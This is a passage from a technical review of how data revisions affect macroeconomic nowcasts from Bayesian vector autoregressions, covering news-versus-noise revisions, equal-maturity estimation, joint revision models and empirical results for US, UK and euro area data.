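A random walk in the logarithm of GDP responds to a revision differently from a model of growth rates. The random walk forecasts that GDP will equal its latest level plus normal growth. If a revision raises the latest level by 1 percent, the forecast level also rises by 1 percent, and forecast growth does not change.

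US GDP for the first quarter of 2014 is a useful test case. In the vintages that Clements and Galvão reproduce, real GDP for that quarter was revised down by about 0.7 percent, from 15,946.6 billion dollars in the second-quarter vintage to 15,831.7 billion in the third-quarter vintage. The previous quarter's figure was revised down by much less, so first-quarter growth was revised from 0.1 to −2.1 percent at an annual rate.

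Now take three simple models and recalculate their forecasts of second-quarter growth, with the coefficients fixed:

| Model | Change in forecast growth, points at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Growth rates, coefficient of 0.4 on last quarter's growth | −0.9 |
| Log levels, random walk | 0 |
| Log levels, coefficients of 1.21 and −0.21 on the last two quarters | −0.5 |

The third model is roughly the quarterly equivalent of a monthly random walk, as the discussion of lag decay showed. A mixed-frequency model with monthly random walks therefore passes some of a GDP revision into the growth nowcast, because a weaker quarter probably ended at a lower level than its average.

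If the coefficient on the last level is slightly below 1, a downward revision can raise forecast growth. With a coefficient of 0.95, the model forecasts that GDP will recover 5 percent of the lost level in the next quarter, which adds about 0.14 points to growth at an annual rate. A tighter random-walk prior that moved the coefficient to 0.975 would halve that addition. It would pass more of the revision into the forecast level and less into forecast growth, so a claim that a prior makes a nowcast "more stable" is ambiguous unless it specifies the level or growth.

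These calculations agree with earlier work by Howrey, which Croushore summarises. Howrey found that forecasts of levels were very sensitive to data revisions and that forecasts of growth rates were much less sensitive.

### How far revisions have moved forecasts

The quarterly VAR of Schorfheide and Song is a rare case where the effect of revisions can be seen alone, because nothing else could change its forecasts between the end of October and the end of December 2008. As noted earlier, the forecasts changed only slightly. Schorfheide and Song re-estimated the model each month with the hyperparameters fixed, so the change combines the effects of revised data and re-estimated coefficients, but not of a new prior tightness. The model also uses log levels and a prior centred on a random walk, which tends to keep revisions out of the growth forecast, so the forecasts of a model in growth rates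 might have changed more. The example covers only three months of revisions to one quarter, so it cannot show what a comprehensive update would do.

Choosing a new tightness for the prior would probably have added little. When Schorfheide and Song repeated their search on later vintages, which contained revised history as well as new observations, the best values on their coarse grid hardly changed.

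Stark and Croushore found much larger movements over longer periods. They forecast US output growth one quarter ahead with a model that used only past growth. Depending on the data vintage, forecasts from the same sample period ranged from 1.13 to 2.87 percent for the first quarter of 1970 and from 4.89 to 10.68 percent for the fourth quarter of 1975.

The underlying figures had changed just as much. Output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2 percent in the first release, 9.6 percent in the February 1981 vintage and 5.0 percent by May 2000. With a coefficient of 0.4 on last quarter's growth, replacing the first release with the 1981 figure would alone raise the next quarter's forecast by almost 1.8 percentage points.

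On average over the second half of the 1970s, the range of the forecasts was about three-quarters as wide as the range of the published growth rates. In the third quarter of 1978, the forecast range was nearly three times as wide (3.54 percentage points against 1.32). Stark and Croushore attribute such cases to unusually large revisions to the figures from which the forecasts start. Their procedure may also have contributed, because it reselected the number of lags for each vintage. A small revision could therefore add or remove a lag, whereas adjusting a BVAR's tightness changes all its coefficients a little.

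The two sets of results are compatible. Stark and Croushore compared vintages up to three decades apart, with several changes of definition and base year between them, for a decade when relative prices moved sharply. Schorfheide and Song compared vintages one or two months apart, so their results are more relevant to a forecaster who wants to know how far this month's nowcast might move by next month. Stark and Croushore's results are more relevant to someone who tests a model on today's data and assumes it would have given the same forecasts in the past.

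### Model rankings in real time

Revisions can also change which model looks best. In *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, Pfarrhofer (2020) used the same Bayesian VARs to forecast inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate in the United States and the euro area twice, once with the monthly vintages available at the time and once with truncated data from the final vintage. Both sets of forecasts were compared with the final vintage.

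The models had 3, 6 or 11 series and either constant or time-varying coefficients. Each came with and without five variables summarizing the rest of a data set of more than 90 series, which makes 12 models for each economy. All had stochastic volatility, two lags and a horseshoe prior.

Pfarrhofer ranked the models by their total log score in each test and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0 means that 33 of them are in opposite orders.

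For the United States, the correlation was close to 1 after 2010, but for forecasts one quarter ahead it fell to about 0 during and just after the 2007–2009 recession. In the euro area, the correlation for forecasts one month ahead was negative in some periods, and for forecasts one quarter ahead it turned negative after the debt crisis. The smallest model with constant coefficients and no summary variables ranked first for forecasts one month ahead on revised data but second to last in real time. For forecasts one year ahead, the two tests mostly agreed in both economies.

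The real-time forecasts also had wider intervals, partly because the models had to fill in missing figures. During the 2007–2009 recession, one of the small models consistently predicted lower euro area unemployment from real-time data than from revised data, and the forecasts from revised data tracked the actual rise better.

Pfarrhofer's comparison gives a strong reason not to choose a model on revised data alone, but it does not isolate the effect of revisions. The real-time data had a ragged edge and the cut-off data did not, so the two runs differ in missing figures as well as revised ones. A third run, with the final vintage's values and the real-time gaps, would have separated the two causes. The distinction matters most for the euro area, where figures come out later and the rankings differed most. Rankings also don't show the size of the differences, so two models with nearly equal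 scores can swap places after a trivial change.

The study does not include quarterly GDP. Every model uses the same type of prior, so the study cannot show whether a different prior would have made the rankings more stable.

### Output-gap estimates

The most direct test of revised data with fixed coefficients comes from work on the output gap, the percentage by which GDP is above or below its trend. Central banks use it to judge how much spare capacity the economy has. The Beveridge–Nelson method defines the trend as the long-range forecast of GDP minus the normal growth expected along the way. In a model with one lag of growth and a coefficient φ, this gives

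gap = −φ/(1 − φ) × (latest growth − average growth)

Raising the latest growth figure by 1 point lowers the gap by 0.67 points when φ = 0.4 and by 0.25 points when φ = 0.2. If φ is 0, GDP is a random walk and the gap is always zero.

A standard prior on growth rates therefore creates a difficulty. Larger models need more shrinkage, and more shrinkage toward a random walk makes the gap smaller whatever the data show. Morley and Wong (2017), in *Estimating and Accounting for the Output Gap with Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, avoid this with an extra prior on the sum of the coefficients on GDP growth's own lags. They centre it on

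ρ = 1 − 1/√δ

where δ is the share of the variance of GDP forecast errors that comes from permanent shocks. They set δ to 0.25, so ρ is −1. In a model of GDP growth alone, a 1-point surprise in growth then raises GDP by 1/(1 − ρ) = 0.5 points in the long run, and 0.5² gives back the 0.25.

Morley and Wong choose the prior's overall tightness by the accuracy of one-quarter-ahead forecasts of GDP growth, starting with 20 years of data. The best prior standard deviations were 0.49 with 8 variables, 0.11 with 23 and 0.04 with 138. The three models produced similar output gaps, but dropping unemployment from the 23-variable model changed the estimate substantially. Tightness and model size change together in this comparison, so it does not show how a given model's output gap responds to tightness or to revisions.

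Berger, Morley and Wong (2020), in *Nowcasting the Output Gap*, applied the method to a stacked mixed-frequency VAR with GDP growth and nine monthly series. They chose the tightness in the same way but centred every coefficient on 0. To measure the effect of revisions, they recalculated the output gap for each quarter from the first complete vintage of GDP, unemployment, industrial production and housing starts, keeping the coefficients estimated from the full 1967 to 2019 sample. This gap was almost perfectly correlated with the one from the final data.

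This corresponds to step 2 of the procedure above and shows that revised data alone hardly mattered for this model. One reason, as Berger and colleagues point out, is that the most informative series (a credit risk spread, consumer sentiment and the unemployment rate) are barely revised, if at all.

With all the monthly data for the second quarter of 2020, the model's nowcast of GDP growth was −3.7 percent, while the advance estimate was −9.5 percent (neither figure is annualized). The estimated gap was −8.3 percent both before and after that release. If a surprise of nearly 6 points in GDP growth leaves the gap unchanged, an ordinary revision to GDP can hardly move it. This result does not carry over to nowcasts of GDP growth, which are less robust. At the start of a quarter, before any monthly data were available, the nowcast of the gap had a correlation of 0.98 with the final estimate,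 compared with 0.70 for growth.

Berger and colleagues left the effect of re-estimation largely untested, because the model needs a long sample both to estimate the coefficients and to choose the prior's tightness. However, they calculated a real-time gap with coefficients estimated only from data up to 1990. From 1990 to 2019, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) final estimates, slightly higher than the 0.92 for the CBO's own real-time estimates. The old coefficients evidently remained useful for decades, but these correlations do not show how much the model's own gap would have changed with new ones.

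Their results for the pandemic suggest that the effect can be very large. The table shows the estimated gap for the second quarter of 2020, in percent.

| Model | Coefficients from data to 2019 | Re-estimated with data to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | −8.3 | −8.0 |
| With payroll employment and unemployment claims | −31.2 | −8.2 |
| With payroll employment and the logarithm of claims | −14.4 | −9.2 |

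Before 2020, the gaps from the two larger models had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 with the main model's, so the earlier estimates gave no sign of this change. New extreme observations caused it, not revisions to old ones. Still, a test that holds the coefficients fixed would not have shown any of it.

*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) tests re-estimation more directly, using growing samples. The estimates became more stable as the samples grew, and from 2017 onward they were very close to the final ones. The study also considers freezing the parameters at their pre-pandemic values, which removes the effect of re-estimation.

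### Prior and vintage together

No published study appears to vary the prior and the vintage together and report how the nowcast changes. The closest ones each vary part of the combination:

| Study | Vintage of the data | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Stark and Croushore | Varied, for the same forecast | None, but the number of lags could change |
| Pfarrhofer | Real-time vintages against the final one | The same throughout |
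| Berger and colleagues | First vintages against the final one | The same, with fixed coefficients |
| Carriero and colleagues | Revised data only | Several degrees of tightness |
| Ankargren and colleagues | One real-time vintage per forecast | Three types |

The US test by Ankargren and colleagues comes closest to measuring how the prior affects a nowcast's response to data revisions, because it compared priors on real-time data and scored the nowcasts against two different releases of GDP. But changing the release used for scoring leaves the vintage of the model's input data unchanged. The test can therefore show which prior forecasts a given release best, but not under which prior a revision would have moved the nowcast most.

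A forecaster also cannot simply combine the separate findings. Studies that fix the prior measure how revisions affect the nowcast at only one degree of shrinkage. Studies that fix the data vintage show how the prior affects accuracy, but two priors can be equally accurate on average and still pass on very different shares of a revision. In the one-variable example, the tight prior centred on 0 passed on 0.2 of the revision, while the tight prior centred on 1 passed on 0.7. Nobody has estimated how large this difference is for a real mixed-frequency nowcast.

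The calculation would not be difficult. For each pair of successive vintages, a researcher could run the five steps above under, say, three degrees of tightness and two prior means, with the same gaps in the data each time. Monthly vintages since the late 1990s would provide more than 300 pairs. The researcher should report the annual and comprehensive updates separately, because they are far fewer and revise much more of the history.

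The effect of a data revision needs to be traced for forecast intervals as well as point nowcasts. *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models* (2022) notes that even studies using real-time vintages and time-varying volatility do not explicitly consider how revisions affect the measurement of forecast uncertainty. Under a given prior, a revision could barely change the nowcast, yet the intervals could still be too narrow to cover the later figures.

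Old vintages also cannot reproduce everything that affected nowcasts at the time. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (2020) argues that a fully credible real-time evaluation needs nowcasts that forecasters produced and permanently recorded at the time, because software errors, code changes and problems at the statistical agencies also affect real nowcasts. A forecaster can start such a record by saving each month's nowcast under two or three priors, along with the vintage and the coefficient draws.

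## Modelling revisions inside the forecasting system

The conventional approach, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) calls it, is to estimate the model on the newest vintage, which mixes heavily revised old figures with barely revised recent ones. The old figures are far more numerous, so they largely determine the coefficients, which the forecaster then applies to the recent figures. Kishor and Koenig objected in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision* (2005) that this approach ignores revisions altogether. They also compared it to building a cider press and feeding it oranges, in a later version of the paper that Clements and Galvão quote in their 2019 survey.

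### News and noise

The right correction depends on why the agency revises its figures. Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions*, distinguish two pure cases. A revision is noise if the early figure equals the true value plus an unrelated measurement error:

early figure = true value + ζ,  cov(true value, ζ) = 0

A revision is news if the early figure was the best estimate possible at the time, and the revision adds information that the agency did not yet have:

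true value = early figure + ν,  cov(early figure, ν) = 0

Noise makes early figures more variable than later ones, so unusually high early figures tend to be revised down and unusually low ones up. If the revisions are news instead, the later figures are more variable, and the direction of a revision can't be predicted from the early figure.

Suppose true GDP growth, measured as a deviation from its average, is 0.4 times the previous quarter's value plus a shock with a variance of 4. Growth was 1 point above average last quarter, so the model predicts 0.4 for this one. The agency's source data show 2.4 but contain a measurement error with a variance of 1. The best estimate gives the source data a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8:

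0.4 + 0.8 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 2.0

If the agency publishes the raw 2.4, the later revision will be noise, and the forecaster should use 2.0 instead. If the agency shrinks the estimate itself and publishes 2.0, the later revision will be news, and the forecaster should use the published figure. Shrinking it again would give 1.68, which is too low.

A forecaster can use regressions to test whether revisions are news or noise. A revision is not pure news if the early figure helps predict it, and not pure noise if it is correlated with the later figure. In a study of 25 US series that Clements and Galvão cite, revisions looked like news in nine series and like noise in seven, and the tests were inconclusive for the other nine. Revisions to US GDP appear to be mostly news.

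### Estimating on figures of equal maturity

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger proposed the simplest remedy in 2003. Instead of taking every figure from the newest vintage, the forecaster takes each quarter's first release, and takes its lagged values from the vintage before:

y(t) in vintage t+1 = β₀ + β₁ × [y(t−1) in vintage t] + … + error

The table shows the last three observations that each method would use in early 2015 to forecast US GDP growth. The growth rates are quarterly percentages, not annualised, and come from the vintages that Clements and Galvão reproduce.

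| Quarter | Newest vintage: growth | Newest vintage: previous quarter | Equal maturity: growth | Equal maturity: previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Q2 | 1.12 | −0.53 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 2014 Q3 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2014 Q4 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The forecast for the first quarter of 2015 starts from 0.65, the first release of the previous quarter's growth. In the equal-maturity columns, the previous quarter's growth is also always a first release, so the regression estimates the relationship that the forecaster will use.

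In the noise example, true growth has a variance of 4.76 and first releases have a variance of 5.76. A regression on fully revised data gives a coefficient of 0.4, but the best coefficient for a first release is 0.4 × 4.76/5.76, or about 0.33. After a first release of 2.4, using the smaller coefficient lowers the forecast for the next quarter from 0.96 to 0.79.

With news and a single lag, both methods give the same coefficient in a large sample, but their forecast intervals differ. If the revision has a variance of 1 and the other shocks have a variance of 4, the conventional method gives the next first release a standard deviation of 2.24 instead of the correct 2.04, so its intervals are about 10 percent too wide. With noise of the same size, it gives 2.00 instead of 2.27, so its intervals are about 12 percent too narrow.

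Equal-maturity estimation needs no new software, but it needs a vintage for every past quarter. It is designed to predict the next first release and does not estimate what growth in the latest quarter really was.

### Estimating true values and revisions together

Kishor and Koenig's method does produce that estimate. For quarterly data it works as follows:

1. Choose the release that counts as the truth, such as the eighth quarterly estimate, which comes about two years after the first.
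2. Set up a VAR in the true values. Its estimation sample ends about two years before the forecast date, because later quarters have no true values yet.
3. Add equations that describe how far each earlier release was from the truth. Estimate them jointly with the VAR and allow their shocks to be correlated with the VAR's. This correlation lets the model handle news as well as noise.
4. Run the Kalman filter over the last two years to estimate the true values from the releases available so far.
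5. Forecast from these estimates. To predict a first release, add the expected gap between a first release and the truth.

For the raw figure of 2.4 in the example, step 4 gives 2.0. The filter can also use past errors. Suppose 40 percent of the error in one first release carries over to the next, and last quarter's first release was 0.5 points too high. The filter then takes 0.2 off the new figure before weighting it:

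0.4 + 0.8 × (2.4 − 0.2 − 0.4) = 1.84

The drawback is a much larger model. With four series, two of which are revised and have eight releases each, the model has 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 equations instead of four.

### A VAR of successive releases

A vintage-based VAR avoids hidden true values by making each release a separate variable. With three releases, the vector for the vintage of early 2015 contains the first estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2014, the second estimate for the third quarter and the third estimate for the second quarter. The model relates this vector to the one from the vintage before:

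y(vintage t+1) = c + Γ y(vintage t) + ε

The first equation forecasts growth in the new quarter, and the others forecast revisions to quarters already published.

US GDP goes through three rounds of annual revisions, and covering them takes 14 releases. That means 14 × 14 = 196 coefficients for one series and 784 for two. The later releases still seem worth including. *Forecasting with vector autoregressive models of data vintages* (Clements and Galvão, 2013) found that, for US output growth and inflation, models with annual revisions forecast better than models with only the first two releases. Matching the model more closely to the seasonal timing of the revisions added little.

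A prior can make so many coefficients manageable. Carriero, Clements and Galvao (2015), in *Forecasting with Bayesian multivariate vintage-based VARs*, use a prior under which revisions after the first few releases are largely unpredictable. If a revision is unpredictable, the best forecast of a quarter's next figure is its current figure. A normal prior therefore has a mean of 1 for the coefficient on the preceding release of the same quarter, and 0 for the other coefficients in that equation.

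The usual random-walk prior would centre the wrong coefficient on 1. In this model, the own lag of the third estimate for the second quarter is the third estimate for the first quarter, which covers a different period.

Small prior variances suit the equations for later releases, and larger ones suit those for the first few releases, whose revisions may be predictable. A variance of zero would impose the prior belief as an exact restriction, which Clements and Galvão describe as another way to keep the model small.

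Suppose least squares gives 0.90 for the coefficient linking the fifth estimate of a quarter's growth to the fourth, with a standard error of 0.1. The prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the least-squares estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the posterior mean is 0.98. If the fourth estimate is 2 points above average, the model predicts a downward revision of 0.04 points, whereas least squares would predict 0.2. Forecasters often centre the prior on 0 for growth rates. An equally tight prior centred there would give a coefficient of 0.18 and predict a downward revision of 1.64 points.

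This prior is an assumption about how a statistical agency works, so it can be checked against past vintages, whereas most shrinkage priors are convenient guesses about the economy. If the annual revisions correct measurement errors in a regular way, a tight prior will hide that pattern.

Carriero and colleagues report that their model forecast post-revision inflation markedly better than other models in the literature. They make no such claim about output growth in their abstract. The model also covers revisions to several series at once, so an early revision to output can help predict revisions to inflation. But the comparison changes both the prior about revisions and the number of series, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the prior.

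### Results for the United States and the United Kingdom

In *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, Clements and Galvão (2022) added equal-maturity estimation and Kishor and Koenig's method to BVARs with stochastic volatility. The models are quarterly and contain GDP growth, GDP deflator inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate, with four lags and a Minnesota prior. The Gibbs sampler for the joint model has an extra step that draws the true values for recent quarters, much as a mixed-frequency model draws monthly GDP.

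The evaluation covers 68 US forecasts from 2000 to 2017, using data starting in 1965, and 50 UK forecasts from 2004 to 2017, using data starting in about 1990. The table shows the gain in average log score over the conventional method. An asterisk marks gains significant at the 10 percent level in a one-sided test.

| Forecast | Scored against | US, equal maturity | US, joint model | UK, equal maturity | UK, joint model |
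|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, next quarter | First release | −0.01 | 0.10* | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Growth, next quarter | Eighth release | −0.16 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Growth, one year ahead | First release | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.45 | 1.57* |
| Growth, one year ahead | Eighth release | −0.15 | 0.05* | −0.63 | 1.94* |
| Inflation, next quarter | First release | 0.05 | 0.11* | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Inflation, next quarter | Eighth release | 0.01 | 0.12* | −0.01 | −0.07 |
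| Inflation, one year ahead | First release | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | Eighth release | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The joint model helped most with US forecasts for the next quarter. For US inflation, it produced better forecast distributions, although its RMSE was 2 to 3 percent higher than the conventional model's. For US growth measured by the first release, its RMSE was 6 percent lower.

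The UK gains of 1.57 and 1.94 are very large but barely significant. The conventional model's average log score was −3.5 against the first release and −4.8 against the eighth, compared with about −1 in the United States. Its RMSE was only 0.7 to 0.8 points, so scores that low suggest that a few outcomes, probably in 2008 and 2009, fell far outside very narrow forecast distributions. The point forecasts are firmer evidence for the joint model, which lowered the RMSE for UK growth a year ahead by 9 to 13 percent.

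Differences in the revisions may explain part of the contrast between the countries. In the United States, revisions to growth and inflation have a correlation of −0.28 measured from the first release and −0.48 from the second, and a joint model can use this correlation. In the United Kingdom, the correlations are close to zero. UK figures also continued to change substantially after the eighth release, so the model's "true" values were less final there. The UK sample is also about 25 years shorter.

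A smaller US model that treats the second release as the truth needs only six equations. It achieved about three-quarters of the larger model's gain for next-quarter forecasts of the first release, although its gain for inflation was not significant.

Equal-maturity estimation did not significantly improve the log score in any of these comparisons. It did better in models with constant shock variances, where it lowered the RMSE for the first release of next-quarter US growth by 8 percent and raised the log score by 0.10. Clements and Galvão suggest that stochastic volatility already captures some of the difference between old and recent figures, because a model can treat a difference in variability between heavily revised and barely revised data as a change in the size of shocks.

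They tested this on 288 simulated data sets in which the true volatility was constant. Adding stochastic volatility to the conventional model improved the log score for growth a year ahead, measured against the first release, in 60 percent of the data sets, but it worsened the average log score by 0.18. The simulation therefore supports their explanation only weakly. It gives better support to equal-maturity estimation in constant-variance models, where the method lowered the RMSE for the first release of growth by 10 percent for the next quarter but only 1 percent a year ahead.

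### Adding revisions to a finished forecast

An institution may want to keep its nowcasting model and still know how far a later release could differ from the nowcast. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, splits the later figure into three parts:

later release = forecast + error in forecasting the first release + revision

The method adds each past forecast error to the current forecast to get a possible first release, then predicts the revision from that release and the month of the year. It then averages the resulting distributions for the later release. For example, a forecast of 2.4 percent with past errors of −1 and +1 gives possible first releases of 1.4 and 3.4 percent. If past revisions averaged 0.1 × (first release − 2), the two distributions for the later release centre on 1.34 and 3.54 percent.

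The revision equation can use periods for which the institution has no archived forecast. For inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, Kuang typically had 258 past revisions but only 49 periods with both a forecast error and a revision.

Kuang tested the method on changes in US inflation from 2022 to 2025, starting from the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts. The 134 outcomes cover headline and core CPI and PCE inflation. The table pools them and gives results for 90 percent intervals. The interval score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside it, so lower is better.

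| Method | Interval score | Outcomes covered | Average width, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision predicted from the first release | 3.37 | 118 | 2.32 |
| Errors and revisions treated as independent | 3.47 | 125 | 2.71 |
| Joint model based on Clements and Galvão | 4.64 | 124 | 4.01 |
| Equal-maturity model | 4.85 | 117 | 3.66 |

The first method's score is 27 percent lower than the joint model's. Treating errors and revisions as independent already lowers the score by 25 percent, so predicting revisions accounts for only a small part of the gain. The first two methods start from the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, while the two benchmark models make their own forecasts from past releases, so the quality of that nowcast probably explains much of the difference.

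The extra revision records were more clearly useful. Adding them to the periods that also had an archived forecast lowered the score from 5.03 to 2.67 for core PCE inflation, but only from 4.33 to 4.13 for headline consumer prices. In a simulation, adding old records improved the score from 4.01 to 3.86 when revisions had always behaved in the same way, but worsened it to 5.02 when the older revisions were 1 point higher on average.

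Forecast errors and revisions may also be related in ways that a short history cannot show. Kuang therefore calculates the lowest probability that any relationship between them would allow. In June 2025, the method that assumes they are independent gave a 98 percent probability that core PCE inflation was slowing, while the lowest possible probability was about 92 percent. The later release showed a slight acceleration. Requiring a probability of at least 95 percent under every possible relationship would have prevented that mistake, but the same rule rejected six of 11 correct conclusions about core consumer prices.

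### When the extra modelling is not worth its cost

Even a correct model of revisions may hardly improve a point forecast. In the noise example, forecasting the next quarter's true growth from the raw first release gives an RMSE of 2.040. Using the filtered estimate instead gives 2.032, which is 0.4 percent lower. Most of the forecast error comes from the next quarter's shock, which neither method can predict. If the coefficient on last quarter's growth were 0.95 instead of 0.4, the improvement would be about 2 percent, so modelling revisions helps more when the series is persistent.

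Modelling revisions brings little benefit for series with few or no revisions, such as unemployment and interest rates. Jacobs and colleagues designed their model for regular, early revisions. They first removed from the data the comprehensive revisions that reflect large changes in method, because a past change in definitions is little help in predicting the next one.

Short samples also favour simple methods. In simulations described in Clements and Galvão's survey, a complex revision model needed a fairly large sample to beat simpler methods, even when that model had generated the data. The survey also reports an earlier study of single-equation models in which Kishor and Koenig's method did no better than equal-maturity estimation for US output growth and inflation. A forecaster whose BVAR has constant shock variances could therefore try equal-maturity estimation first. With stochastic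 volatility, the results above favour the joint model, mainly for intervals.

### Revisions in a mixed-frequency BVAR

None of these forecasting tests used a mixed-frequency BVAR. The model of Jacobs and colleagues comes closest. It splits each release into truth, news and noise in state-space form. They estimated it with Bayesian methods similar to Schorfheide and Song's, but applied it to quarterly Swiss exports and imports, using vintages published monthly.

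Equal-maturity estimation would be easiest in the stacked form, because each row of the data set could take its values from the vintage available just after the quarter and its lags from the vintage before that. In state-space form, a month's hidden GDP must have the same value throughout the model, so it cannot match an early release in one equation and a revised release in the next.

The joint method suits the state-space form better, because both already use a Kalman filter. A revision model would add an error that depends on the release to the measurement equation for GDP:

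first release for the quarter = ⅓ [x_q(July) + x_q(August) + x_q(September)] + revision error

In the earlier three-month example, the estimate of average GDP from the monthly data was 1.0 percent above June, with a variance of 1.17, and the published figure was 1.7. Without a revision error, the estimate moves to 1.7. If the first release contains noise with a variance of 0.5, the release gets a weight of 1.17/(1.17 + 0.5) = 0.7, and the estimate moves only to 1.49. If the revisions were news, the error would also have to be correlated with the shocks to GDP, as in Kishor and Koenig's method.

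Modelling eight releases of GDP alone in this way would add seven revision equations. Monthly indicators would add many more, because two years of monthly vintages contain about 24 releases of each figure. The estimates would also depend more on the prior, because a gap between published GDP and the model's estimate could come from either the hidden monthly path or a measurement error. A forecaster could start with GDP and payroll-based series such as hours worked, and use past vintages to set the prior for the size of their revisions.
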